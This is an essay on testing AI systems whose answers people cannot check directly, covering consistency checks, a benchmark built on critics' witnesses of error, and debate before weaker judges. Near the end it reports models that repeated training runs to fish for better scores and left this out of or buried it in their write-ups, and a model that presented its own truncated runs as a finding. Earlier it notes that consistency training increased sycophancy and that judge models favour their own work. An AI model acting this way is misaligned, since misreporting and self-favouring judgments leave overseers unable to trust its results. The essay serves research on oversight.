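Guevara and colleagues give explicit results for up to six gluons, and the six-gluon expression has 32 terms. In one region of the half-collinear case, GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured a simple formula for any number of gluons, and an internal OpenAI model proved it. Apart from standard factors, the amplitude there is always 1, −1 or 0. The researchers checked the formula by hand with a standard recursion that is equivalent to adding up all the diagrams. They also confirmed that it behaves as a known theorem requires when one gluon's energy approaches zero. A follow-up, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), finds the same kind of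 exception for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

An exam that asks for the single-minus amplitude of five gluons would probably have "zero" in its answer key, and a system that answered "not always" would lose a mark. The friction question in the Yale audit was similar, because the examiner remembered a rule but forgot its condition. The old rule is still right for ordinary collisions. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026), written after the discovery, still derives it and then mentions the half-collinear exception. A system that answered only "nonzero" would be further from the truth than the textbook. Testers should ask the system to state the conditions and, as with general relativity, to give a number.

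### What a proof leaves to observation

The gluon formula is a result about the equations that physicists use for gluons, and it would be just as true if real gluons obeyed different equations. A proof can show what a theory predicts, or that its assumptions contradict each other, but it takes experiments like those in the previous section to test whether the predictions match the world.

If Einstein's colleagues had used a proof checker in 1915 to study the part of Mercury's orbital motion that the other planets don't cause, it would have accepted a derivation of zero from Newton's theory, one of about 18 arcseconds a century from Einstein's 1913 draft, and one of about 43 from general relativity. All three derivations are valid, so only observations of Mercury could show which theory was right about its orbit.

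## Checking a system's answers against each other

Proof can't settle most questions about the world, and the experiment that would settle one may be years away. Meanwhile, testers can look for sets of answers that can't all be right, as Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Suppose a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a football World Cup but a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. A tester who knows nothing about football can tell that at least one of these figures is wrong, though not which, because a team can't win the tournament without surviving the group stage.

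This method compares a system's answers only with each other, unlike the earlier tests of agreement between different judges. It needs a rule that links the correct answers to several questions, but nobody has to know those answers.

### Chess positions that should get the same score

Chess engines play far better than people, so no human can say whether an engine's score for a difficult position is right. But even a beginner knows that some pairs of positions must have the same value. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), on four rules of this kind:

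- Swapping the two players' set-ups, so that White has Black's position and Black has White's, changes nothing.
- Rotating or reflecting a board changes nothing if it has no pawns and neither side can castle.
- If a player has only one legal move, making it doesn't change the value of the position.
- Playing the engine's own recommended move shouldn't change the value much either.

The table shows how often two scores that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

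| Rule | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only one legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped set-ups | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Some of the rare failures were severe. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. Once Black made that move, Leela's estimate dropped to zero, because the move allowed White to force checkmate. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced such failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. When Fluri and colleagues used an evolutionary search to maximise the mismatch between Leela's estimates, instead of picking positions at random, they found up to nine times as many serious failures.

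The pawnless boards were random arrangements that rarely occur in real games, so the first row probably overstates how much these failures matter in play. The other rows use positions from real games, and Leela's answers contradicted each other there too. Leela would still beat any human tester, so although a contradiction proves that a system has made a mistake, it is weak evidence that the system is less capable than its testers.

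### Forecasts that guarantee a loss

The probabilities a system gives to an event and its opposite must also add up to 1. Suppose it gives the event a probability of 0.60 and the opposite 0.50. If it is willing to bet at those prices, it will pay 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if the event happens, and 0.50 for a ticket that returns 1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost 1.10 and return 1 whatever happens, so the system is sure to lose 0.10. If the two probabilities added up to 0.90, someone could buy both tickets from the system and be sure to make a profit.

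*Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes avoiding such losses as the classical requirement for a set of probabilities, and notes that people violate it in systematic ways. For instance, when people judge the probabilities of three or more possibilities that cover every case, the total tends to exceed 1. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar errors in GPT-4.

Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, about events still years away. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

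| Rule | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities can move only one way, such as sports records | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

By Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A), because both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. GPT-4's high failure rate on this test is partly due to the scoring. Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of just over 0.04 counted as a strong violation. For an event and its opposite, the sum of the two probabilities had to differ from 1 by more than 0.2.

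### Bail decisions that change the wrong way

For the third task, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether 1,560 suspects, taken from real American records, should get bail. Fluri and colleagues made five worse and five better versions of each record, for example by turning a misdemeanour into a felony or adding earlier crimes. A worse record should never help a suspect, but the model broke this rule in 78 cases (5%). Most of these involved an answer of "undecided", and only ten were outright reversals, including three in which the model refused bail and then granted it when the record got worse.

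In a related experiment, a smaller model predicted whether cases before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. When the researchers reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped.

The bail rule is a judgement about fairness, whereas the rule about an event and its opposite follows from the laws of probability. Earlier studies had asked whether a suspect would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues changed the question because they couldn't rule out that, beyond some point, an extra crime lowers the true risk. The rule about sports records has exceptions too, since officials sometimes cancel a record after a failed drug test. If a rule is false, a system that answers every question correctly will seem to contradict itself and wrongly fail. Testers judging a system that may know more than they do should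 therefore prefer rules that hold by logic or arithmetic.

### Satellite clocks and the system that rejects relativity

Relativity predicts two effects on a clock in orbit. Its motion makes it run slower than a clock on the ground, while the weaker gravity makes it run faster. For a circular orbit of radius a, the clock gains time at a rate of about

(GM/c²) × (1/R − 3/(2a)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. Gravity contributes 1/R − 1/a, and motion takes away 1/(2a). A GPS satellite orbits about 26,600 km from the Earth's centre, so gravity adds 45.7 microseconds a day and motion removes 7.2. The clock gains 38.5 microseconds a day, in which time light travels about 11.5 km.

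Satellite navigation has built-in corrections for this. *A New Measurement Method for BDS Inter-Satellite Link*, about China's BeiDou satellites, uses the same formula. Engineers remove the constant part by adjusting the clock's frequency in advance, then calculate a smaller part that varies around the orbit. According to *A Space-Based Autonomous Timekeeping Method Based on Onboard Atomic Clocks*, the standard correction accounts for both the satellite's speed and the Earth's gravity.

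Suppose a system says that neither gravity nor motion affects clocks, but also that GPS is right to correct its satellite clocks for both effects. If the first statement were true, the corrections would make the clocks wrong by 38.5 microseconds a day. Testers can spot this contradiction without deciding whether general relativity is true. To find out which statement is wrong, they need evidence from outside the test. In this case, the corrected clocks keep accurate time, which shows that the first statement is wrong.

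A system doesn't contradict itself if it says only that general relativity is incorrect and that the clock corrections are right, because a successor theory would predict the same clock rates and every other tested result. The tester has to ask about the clock effects themselves and whether the corrections are right, not just whether engineers use them.

It helps to ask linked questions in separate conversations, such as how much gravity adds, how much motion removes and at what height the two effects cancel. They cancel where the bracket in the formula equals zero, at a = 1.5R, or about 3,200 km above the ground. A system with a worked-out theory of clocks should give consistent figures, while one that invents each answer separately will probably give figures that conflict.

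Consistency checks can also count against the accepted view. A system that says general relativity and quantum theory are both exactly true at every scale may well contradict itself, since nobody has reconciled the two. A system that rejects one of them at very high energies could avoid that contradiction.

### Whether consistent systems are more accurate

In 2024, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the sure loss into a common score for ten rules. For an event with probability p and an opposite with probability q, the score is

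−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The score is zero when p, the probability that an event happens, and q, the probability that it doesn't, add up to 1. The pair 0.60 and 0.50 scores about 0.01, the threshold for failing. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 also misses 1 by 0.10, but it scores nearly six times as much because the disagreement is much larger in relative terms. A p of 0.89 implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, while a q of 0.01 means a 1% chance.

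Paleka and colleagues compared these scores with forecasting accuracy on two sets of questions whose outcomes they knew. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate, with overall correlations between 0.49 and 0.85. Scores on the rule P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) correlated most strongly with accuracy, at 0.69 to 0.92. Scores on the simple rule about an event and its opposite had a correlation of at least 0.60 on one set of questions but a negative one on the other.

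The study covered only a few models, and part of the overall link exists because stronger models tend to do better at both. A forecaster can also be consistent without knowing anything. For example, one that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, repeated the comparison with seven recent models. Simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of all possible cases add up to 1, now mostly pass. Potash's harder check asks for a probability directly and also for the pieces needed to calculate it. In one puzzle, a newspaper reports on whether a factory will close. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The chance of closure is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall chance should be

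0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer and the calculated one differed by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 was more than four times as inconsistent as GPT-6.1 Sol on the study's main measure. Models that reasoned longer weren't more consistent.

Within each model, larger mismatches went with larger errors, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Some of this is arithmetic, since two figures that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. When the mismatch was large, the calculated figure was more accurate in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Testers can therefore use mismatches to choose which answers to recheck, but not to decide which of the two figures to believe.

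### Training a system to agree with itself

Even if consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster consistent can make some of its forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, and the smallest repair sets both forecasts to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. But if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the repair makes it worse.

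For a rule as simple as this one, the smallest repair never increases the total squared error of the pair. In the second case, the error falls from 0.04 to 0.025. But the repair may make a correct answer worse to make up for a wrong one. If a system has correctly rejected a theory on one question but still repeats the textbook on ten related ones, a repair could erase the discovery.

Attempts to improve consistency have had mixed results. When Paleka and colleagues automatically adjusted forecasts to satisfy particular rules, the forecasts became more consistent on those rules, but neither consistency on other rules nor accuracy reliably improved. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question, its rate of strong contradictions fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposite questions but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded ones. According to *Aligning Judge Models to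 Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), models that learned from consistent examples of applying several rules tended to do poorly on new scenarios.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues had more success in November 2026. They took forecasts from GPT-5.1, added forecasts for related questions, and trained a smaller model to revise each forecast using the reasoning behind all of them. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, and the measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%. The training also rewarded agreement with real outcomes, so consistency alone doesn't explain the gain. When the smaller model didn't have the reasoning, the improvement in Brier score shrank to 2.7%. A language model without this training made the forecasts perfectly consistent but 4% less accurate.

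Training for consistency without known answers is riskier. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes training a model on its own most common answers, which can help at first but then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own mistakes. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave models faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The training generally reduced cheating on tasks, but it increased sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, more often than it reduced it. Africa and Mani argue that such training tends to remove unstable faults and may strengthen stable ones. If they are right, it could also strengthen a mistaken theory that a system already applies consistently.

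Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, favour training models for consistency, but accept that a model might avoid contradictions by becoming too cautious to say anything useful. They suggest combining consistency training with training that rewards helpful and specific answers.

### Consistently wrong

A system that denies the clock effects can avoid the contradiction by also denying that satellites need the corrections. If it adds that an unadjusted clock in orbit would stay in step with one on the ground, a consistency check will find no fault in its answers, and only readings from real clocks can show that it is wrong.

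A pass is therefore weak evidence for a dissenting theory. Suppose a correct theory would pass a demanding set of checks 90% of the time and a carefully built wrong one 45% of the time. A pass would then double the odds that the dissenter is right, from one to ten thousand in the earlier illustration to one to five thousand. A failure can be more useful, because judges settling a dispute can use a contradiction between two of the system's statements as evidence that at least one is false.

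Fluri and colleagues accept this limit and say testers should never treat a pass as a guarantee of safety. They still want people to develop these checks before AI systems are broadly superhuman, so there is time to find and fix the tests' weaknesses. They also expect contradictions to become so rare in stronger systems that testers will have to search for them deliberately, because random questions will seldom reveal them. I think the later studies strengthen the case for starting early. Paleka and colleagues had to know how the events had turned out to find out which rules were informative, and testers won't have the answers to questions that only the system can answer.

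## Judging one disputed step at a time

A judge can often confirm that an answer contains a particular mistake without knowing the right answer. For example, the judge can see that two of a system's statements contradict each other, or check a counterexample to a mathematical claim. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to build a benchmark with no answer key. Models write the questions, answer them and challenge one another's answers, and the judges rule only on the challenges.

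### A benchmark without an answer key

Marro and colleagues designed this benchmark for what they call the post-comprehension regime, which begins when people can no longer do at least one of four things: reliably write questions that are hard enough for the best models, check a correct answer even when a model proposes one, judge a long answer as a whole, or tell a hard question from an ambiguous or impossible one. The physics exams in the Yale audit already had some of these problems, since experts had written wrong answer keys and left out necessary assumptions.

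Marro and colleagues replace the key with a rule that an answer stands unless a critic produces a witness of error that a judge can verify with limited time and effort. Reading a whole 50-page proof may be too much for the judge, but checking whether line 12 follows from line 11 is usually much easier once a critic has pointed to it. The judge also avoids Goldman's problem of deciding which expert to trust, and the method covers many tasks that nobody has formalized for a proof checker.

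The judge can uphold the witness, reject it or leave it unresolved. Marro and colleagues require that judges never uphold a false witness. If judges meet that requirement, an upheld witness proves the answer is wrong. An answer with no upheld witness may still be wrong if nobody found the error.

Critics can make two other complaints. They can call a question ill-posed, for example because it has two readings with different answers. If the judge agrees, the judge throws out the question and nobody wins. This would probably have happened to the honeycomb question that never stated its formula for the energy. Critics can also call an answer obscure, meaning it leaves out so much that the judge can't check it. If the judge agrees, the answerer loses.

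The obscurity rule stops a system from winning with answers that no one can follow, but it can also cause correct answers to fail. A judge in 1915 who had never studied the mathematics of curved spacetime might have upheld an obscurity complaint against a correct derivation of Mercury's orbit. Testers could avoid this by recording answers ruled obscure separately from answers with a proven error.

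### From question to verdict

One model, the author, writes a question on a given topic and a full answer to it. All the other models may attack both the question and the answer. If the judges uphold even one attack, the question is dropped, so an author can't win with a question it can't answer itself.

A second model then tries to answer the question. If it gives up, the author wins. Otherwise the author reads the answer and either accepts it, which gives the answerer the win, or attacks it with a witness. After an attack, the two models can argue for up to five turns each. Every other model then votes. A unanimous vote is final, while a split vote goes to a person, who sees the disputed claim, the witness and the argument. If that person can't decide, the result doesn't count.

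The judges rule only on the critic's complaint. If the answer is wrong for a different reason, the answerer still wins. If the answerer admits the mistake or supplies a missing step during the argument, the judges treat this as confirming the complaint.

One dispute was about the trace norm, a measure of an operator's size that can be computed from numbers called its eigenvalues. The answer took the square root of the sum of their squares and called the result the trace norm. The critic objected that this is the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, and that the trace norm is the sum of the absolute values. For eigenvalues 3 and 4, the Hilbert–Schmidt norm is 5 and the trace norm is 7, so a judge who knows the definitions can confirm the error without following the rest of the answer.

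The answerer conceded, and five judges upheld the criticism. The sixth, GPT-3.5, wrote that the concession showed the criticism was valid, but then voted for the answerer. Because the vote was split, a person had to decide the case, even though the correct verdict was clear.

### Turning verdicts into scores

Marro and colleagues turn the wins and losses into a ranking with this formula:

Pr(answerer wins) = σ(β − α − δ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

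Here β is the strength of the answerer, α is how hard the author's questions usually are, and δ is how much harder this question is than the author's usual ones. The function σ turns the difference β − α − δ into a probability, with a difference of 0 giving 50%. If β is 2 and α is 0.5, then on a typical question δ is 0, the difference is 1.5 and the answerer wins 82% of the time. On an unusually hard question with a δ of 2.5, the difference is −1 and the answerer wins 27% of the time.

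A program estimates these values by finding the ones that best fit the observed results, with a mild preference for values near zero. Nobody has to set them in advance, so the program can estimate how hard a question is even if no person could.

The value α combines two skills, writing hard questions and finding errors in the answers. Marro and colleagues considered separating them but found that the results don't contain enough information to do so. When an answer survives, the question may have been easy or its author may have missed a mistake, and both cases produce the same record.

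### Eight models and 352 questions

The experiment used eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 branches of mathematics, for a total of 352. The seven other models were to answer each question, which would have given 2,464 answers. Checks before the answering stage eliminated 81 questions, all written by the four weaker models, which left 1,897 results. Only eight of GPT-3.5's 44 questions passed, although it had up to five attempts at each.

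| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| The answerer gave up | 78 |
| The author accepted the answer | 1,201 |
| The author attacked the answer | 618 |

The judge models upheld 566 of the attacks and rejected ten, and 44 went to human judges (the reported counts add up to two more than 618). All the human judges had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, and they could use any tool, including language models. They spent about 90 hours on 186 claims, or roughly half an hour each, and many of those claims came from preliminary trials.

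The resulting ranking had correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' scores on three mathematics contests. Most of this agreement comes from separating the best models of late 2025 from much weaker ones, which almost any mathematics test could do. Four of the models scored above 80% on every contest and the other four scored below 30%, so a ranking that put the strong four first and ordered each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.76.

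Better evidence comes from predicting results on questions that the program hadn't used to estimate the scores. These predictions were right 92% of the time, while always betting on the answerer would have been right 65% of the time. Based on the accuracy figures that Marro and colleagues report for each model, betting on the four strong models and against the four weak ones would have been right roughly 82% of the time. So the scores contain some information beyond the division into two groups.

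### Weak judges in place of people

Marro and colleagues also replaced the human judges with each model in turn and recalculated the ranking. The new rankings hardly differed from the original, with correlations of 0.98 to 1. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the answerers stayed in the same order. The researchers conclude that a judge can reliably settle narrow disputes between systems far more capable than itself.

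However, people had decided at most 44 of the 1,897 results, or five or six for each answerer. If the replacement judges ruled only on those, even bad judging could hardly have changed the ranking. The replacements usually agreed with the people on individual disputes, which is more informative than the ranking.

The mathematics was also simple enough that a specialist could write a reliable answer key. One sample question asks for the singular points of the curve y³ = x⁵ − x⁴, and another for the shape of a standard geometric space. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't study superhuman systems directly, so they use weak judges of strong models as a substitute. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than GPT-5.2, but it had already learned the definitions that most of these disputes depend on. A person judging a new theory may have to learn its concepts before they can understand a witness against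 it.

For some checks, Marro and colleagues treated the verdicts of GPT-5.4, which is stronger than all eight models, as ground truth. GPT-5.4 judged only 16% of GPT-3.5's answers correct but agreed with 95% of its critiques. The researchers infer that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

The 95% figure probably doesn't show that. The paper also reports an F1 score for each critic, which accounts for both false alarms and missed errors. The two sets of figures are consistent only if the critics and GPT-5.4 almost never agreed that an answer was correct, which suggests that the sample consisted almost entirely of attacks. If so, GPT-3.5's attacks were usually justified, but we don't know how many errors it overlooked. Testers of the most capable system would also have no stronger model to use in GPT-5.4's role.

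### Errors that no critic finds

An error that every critic misses counts as a correct answer. To estimate how often this happened, Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 look for pairs of surviving answers to the same question that couldn't both be right. It found 160 among 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%. GPT-3.5 had 62 surviving answers to compare with those of each strong model, and nine of them conflicted, so about one in seven of its surviving answers was probably wrong.

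Among the four strongest models, at most 0.4% of pairs conflicted. Two identical wrong answers don't conflict, so this low rate is reassuring only if the models rarely make the same mistake. But capable models share more errors than chance would predict.

The judge models will also reject a correct answer if they and the author have all learned the same false rule. No person will review that verdict, because people see a dispute only when the judges disagree. In this experiment, more than 90% of attacks succeeded without a human ruling. Testers could measure how often the judges share an error by also sending people a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

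Until then, the answerer's main protection is the argument before the vote, where it can offer its own witness. In the exam question about friction, the answer key relied on the rule that critical damping is fastest. The answerer could offer a counterexample that even a judge who believed the rule could check in a minute. Suppose someone pulls a particle on a spring to one side and lets go. With critical damping and suitable units, its distance from equilibrium after time t is (1 + t)e⁻ᵗ times the starting distance. This is never zero, so the particle approaches equilibrium but never reaches it. With less friction, the particle reaches equilibrium in a finite time and swings past it.

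### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a less capable judge, as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), their main theorem is that a judge who can do only fairly quick calculations can settle any question in the class PSPACE if both debaters argue as well as possible. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

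Suppose a system gives the sum of a table of 1,048,576 numbers, and a critic says the sum is wrong. The judge doesn't have time to add up all the numbers. Instead, the system must state the sum of each half, and the two must add up to its original answer. If that answer is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and the critic picks a wrong half. The system then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks it against the table.

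The judge has done 20 additions and one look-up instead of about a million additions. A system that gives only correct figures can't lose, whichever half the critic picks. A system with a wrong total will lose if the critic knows which half to choose each time. Otherwise, the wrong total may survive, as an unnoticed error does in Marro and colleagues' benchmark.

Real debates rarely divide so neatly, but experiments show some benefit from having an opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews studies that compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. Judges were less accurate with a consultant than with debaters when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human judges made many of their mistakes with consultants because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A company that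 presents its own system's new theory of gravity is like a consultant, so testers would do well to find an opponent for it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a May 2026 paper, applies the same comparison to training, where the judge's verdict becomes the model's reward. Its title gives the main result. The paper also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate worked best at a given gap in ability, but every method worked less well as the supervised system got stronger. *The Oversight Game* also cites evidence that weak judges fail once the gap is too large.

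*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) comes closest to a dispute about an accepted theory. Its debates concerned ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to judge. The researchers ran five experiments with 507 people in total and more than 40 experiments with language models as judges. They gave some of the models mistaken beliefs beforehand, to imitate a judge who starts out wrong.

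Debate helped people correct their judgments, and those who were less confident gained more. The weaker models mostly showed no comparable gain, and debate made them less accurate in some settings. So a weak model is a doubtful substitute for a person, at least when the judge has to weigh evidence rather than check a definition. The result is encouraging for human judges, but less so for physicists judging a rival to general relativity, who would start out very confident. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the tendency to favour one's existing beliefs as a challenge for anyone supervising a stronger system.

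### Judges that prefer their own work

A model acting as a judge may also favour itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that models favour their own judgments, and those of other models from the same family, even after researchers account for quality. Marro and colleagues keep the two models in a dispute off the panel, but other models from the same families can still vote. For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o may both judge a dispute in which GPT-5.2 attacks an answer.

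Judging one claim at a time leaves less room for this bias, as long as a critic can point to the fault. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round, Epoch gave six models one attempt each at 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). One model in that round made a mistake that a critic can point to, and another did poor work that is harder to fault.

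In one task, Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A judge who sees the limit and the cut-off runs can confirm the mistake, whatever they think of the rest of the report. In another task, Fable produced a chart crammed with information where an Epoch designer had drawn a simple one. No single line of Fable's chart was false, so the judge has to compare the two charts as a whole, and a judge that prefers its own style will probably choose the wrong one.

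### A critic's case against a new theory of gravity

Marro and colleagues tested only pure mathematics, not physics. If their rule were applied to a system that rejects general relativity, the critic would have to name a measurement that contradicts the system's own theory.

Suppose the system says that light consists of ordinary particles that fall according to Newton's law. The critic points out that a ray grazing the Sun would then bend by

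2GM/(c²R),

where M and R are the Sun's mass and radius. This comes to 0.87 arcseconds, but astronomers measure about 1.75. The judge has to check a short calculation and look up a published measurement, and can do both without understanding curved spacetime.

If the system answers only "no", it has made no prediction for the critic to attack, but the critic can still complain that the answer is obscure because it gives the judge nothing to check. The system would then lose for failing to support its answer, and the judge wouldn't have to assume that general relativity is right.

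If the system's theory matches every measurement so far, the critic has no witness against it, and the theory stands. General relativity also stands, because the system has no witness against it either. Testers using an ordinary answer key would mark the system wrong. Under the critics' rule, they have to keep both theories, though the two are incompatible, and wait for a measurement that distinguishes between them.

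The better the critics are, the more the new theory's survival should raise our confidence in it. Suppose they would find a failed prediction in 99% of wrong theories and never wrongly report one in a correct theory. Survival then multiplies the odds that the theory is right by 100, from 1:10,000 in the earlier illustration to 1:100. If the critics would catch only half of the wrong theories, survival doubles the odds. Testers can't assume that the critics will keep up with the systems they examine, because *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites research finding that larger models produce work that is harder to criticise, even as they become better critics.

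### When the background assumptions are also in dispute

In mathematics, both sides usually accept the same axioms, so a counterexample ends the argument. But as the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906, a measurement contradicts a theory only in combination with other assumptions, such as that the instrument works and that nothing unseen is affecting the result. Someone whose theory fails a test can always blame one of these assumptions instead, and sometimes they are right.

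In the early 1840s, Uranus was not quite where Newton's theory said it should be. A critic could have cited this as evidence against the theory, and a judge who agreed would have been wrong. Defenders of the theory blamed an unknown planet and calculated where it had to be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury's orbit also differed from the theory's predictions, but the same defence failed there because nobody ever found Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain the difference. A judge in 1860 who saw only the two discrepancies couldn't have known which one was a problem for Newton's theory.

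Faulty equipment can also produce a false result. In 2011, the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, which would contradict relativity. The main cause was a badly connected optical cable.

One way to handle such excuses is to make each one the next disputed step. A defender who blames an unseen planet has to say where it is, and one who blames a cable has to let someone test it. The dispute then narrows, as it did with the table of numbers, until it reaches something both sides accept. A table of that size always needs exactly 20 rounds, but a chain of physical assumptions has no fixed length, and each round may take years.

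One dispute in cosmology is still going through this process. A system with a rival theory could call general relativity's reliance on dark matter a failed prediction, and a defender could reply that dark matter will be found, as Neptune was after astronomers inferred it from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. A judge who can't yet test that reply independently should leave the witness unresolved.

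A disputed experiment can still provide evidence. Suppose a reading contradicts the system's theory, and there is a 5% chance that a false background assumption would produce such a reading even if the theory were right. If the reading is practically certain when the theory is wrong, it divides the odds in the theory's favour by 20. Repeating the experiment with the same equipment adds little if the suspect assumption stays the same. A second experiment that is equally reliable but depends on different assumptions divides the odds by 20 again, for a total factor of 400.

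For this reason, the bending of light is strong evidence. Astronomers have photographed displaced stars during eclipses, and they have measured the same effect with radio telescopes, which don't need an eclipse. Blaming the photographic plates doesn't explain the radio measurements. A single early measurement, such as Freundlich's 2.2 arcseconds, would have been weak evidence against general relativity because nothing independent supported it.

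The judge also needs to know how the experiment was done. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better training method. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. A judge who read only the write-ups could have accepted a false claim. Judges therefore need a record of every run, including the failures, or a repeat of the experiment by someone with no stake in the dispute.
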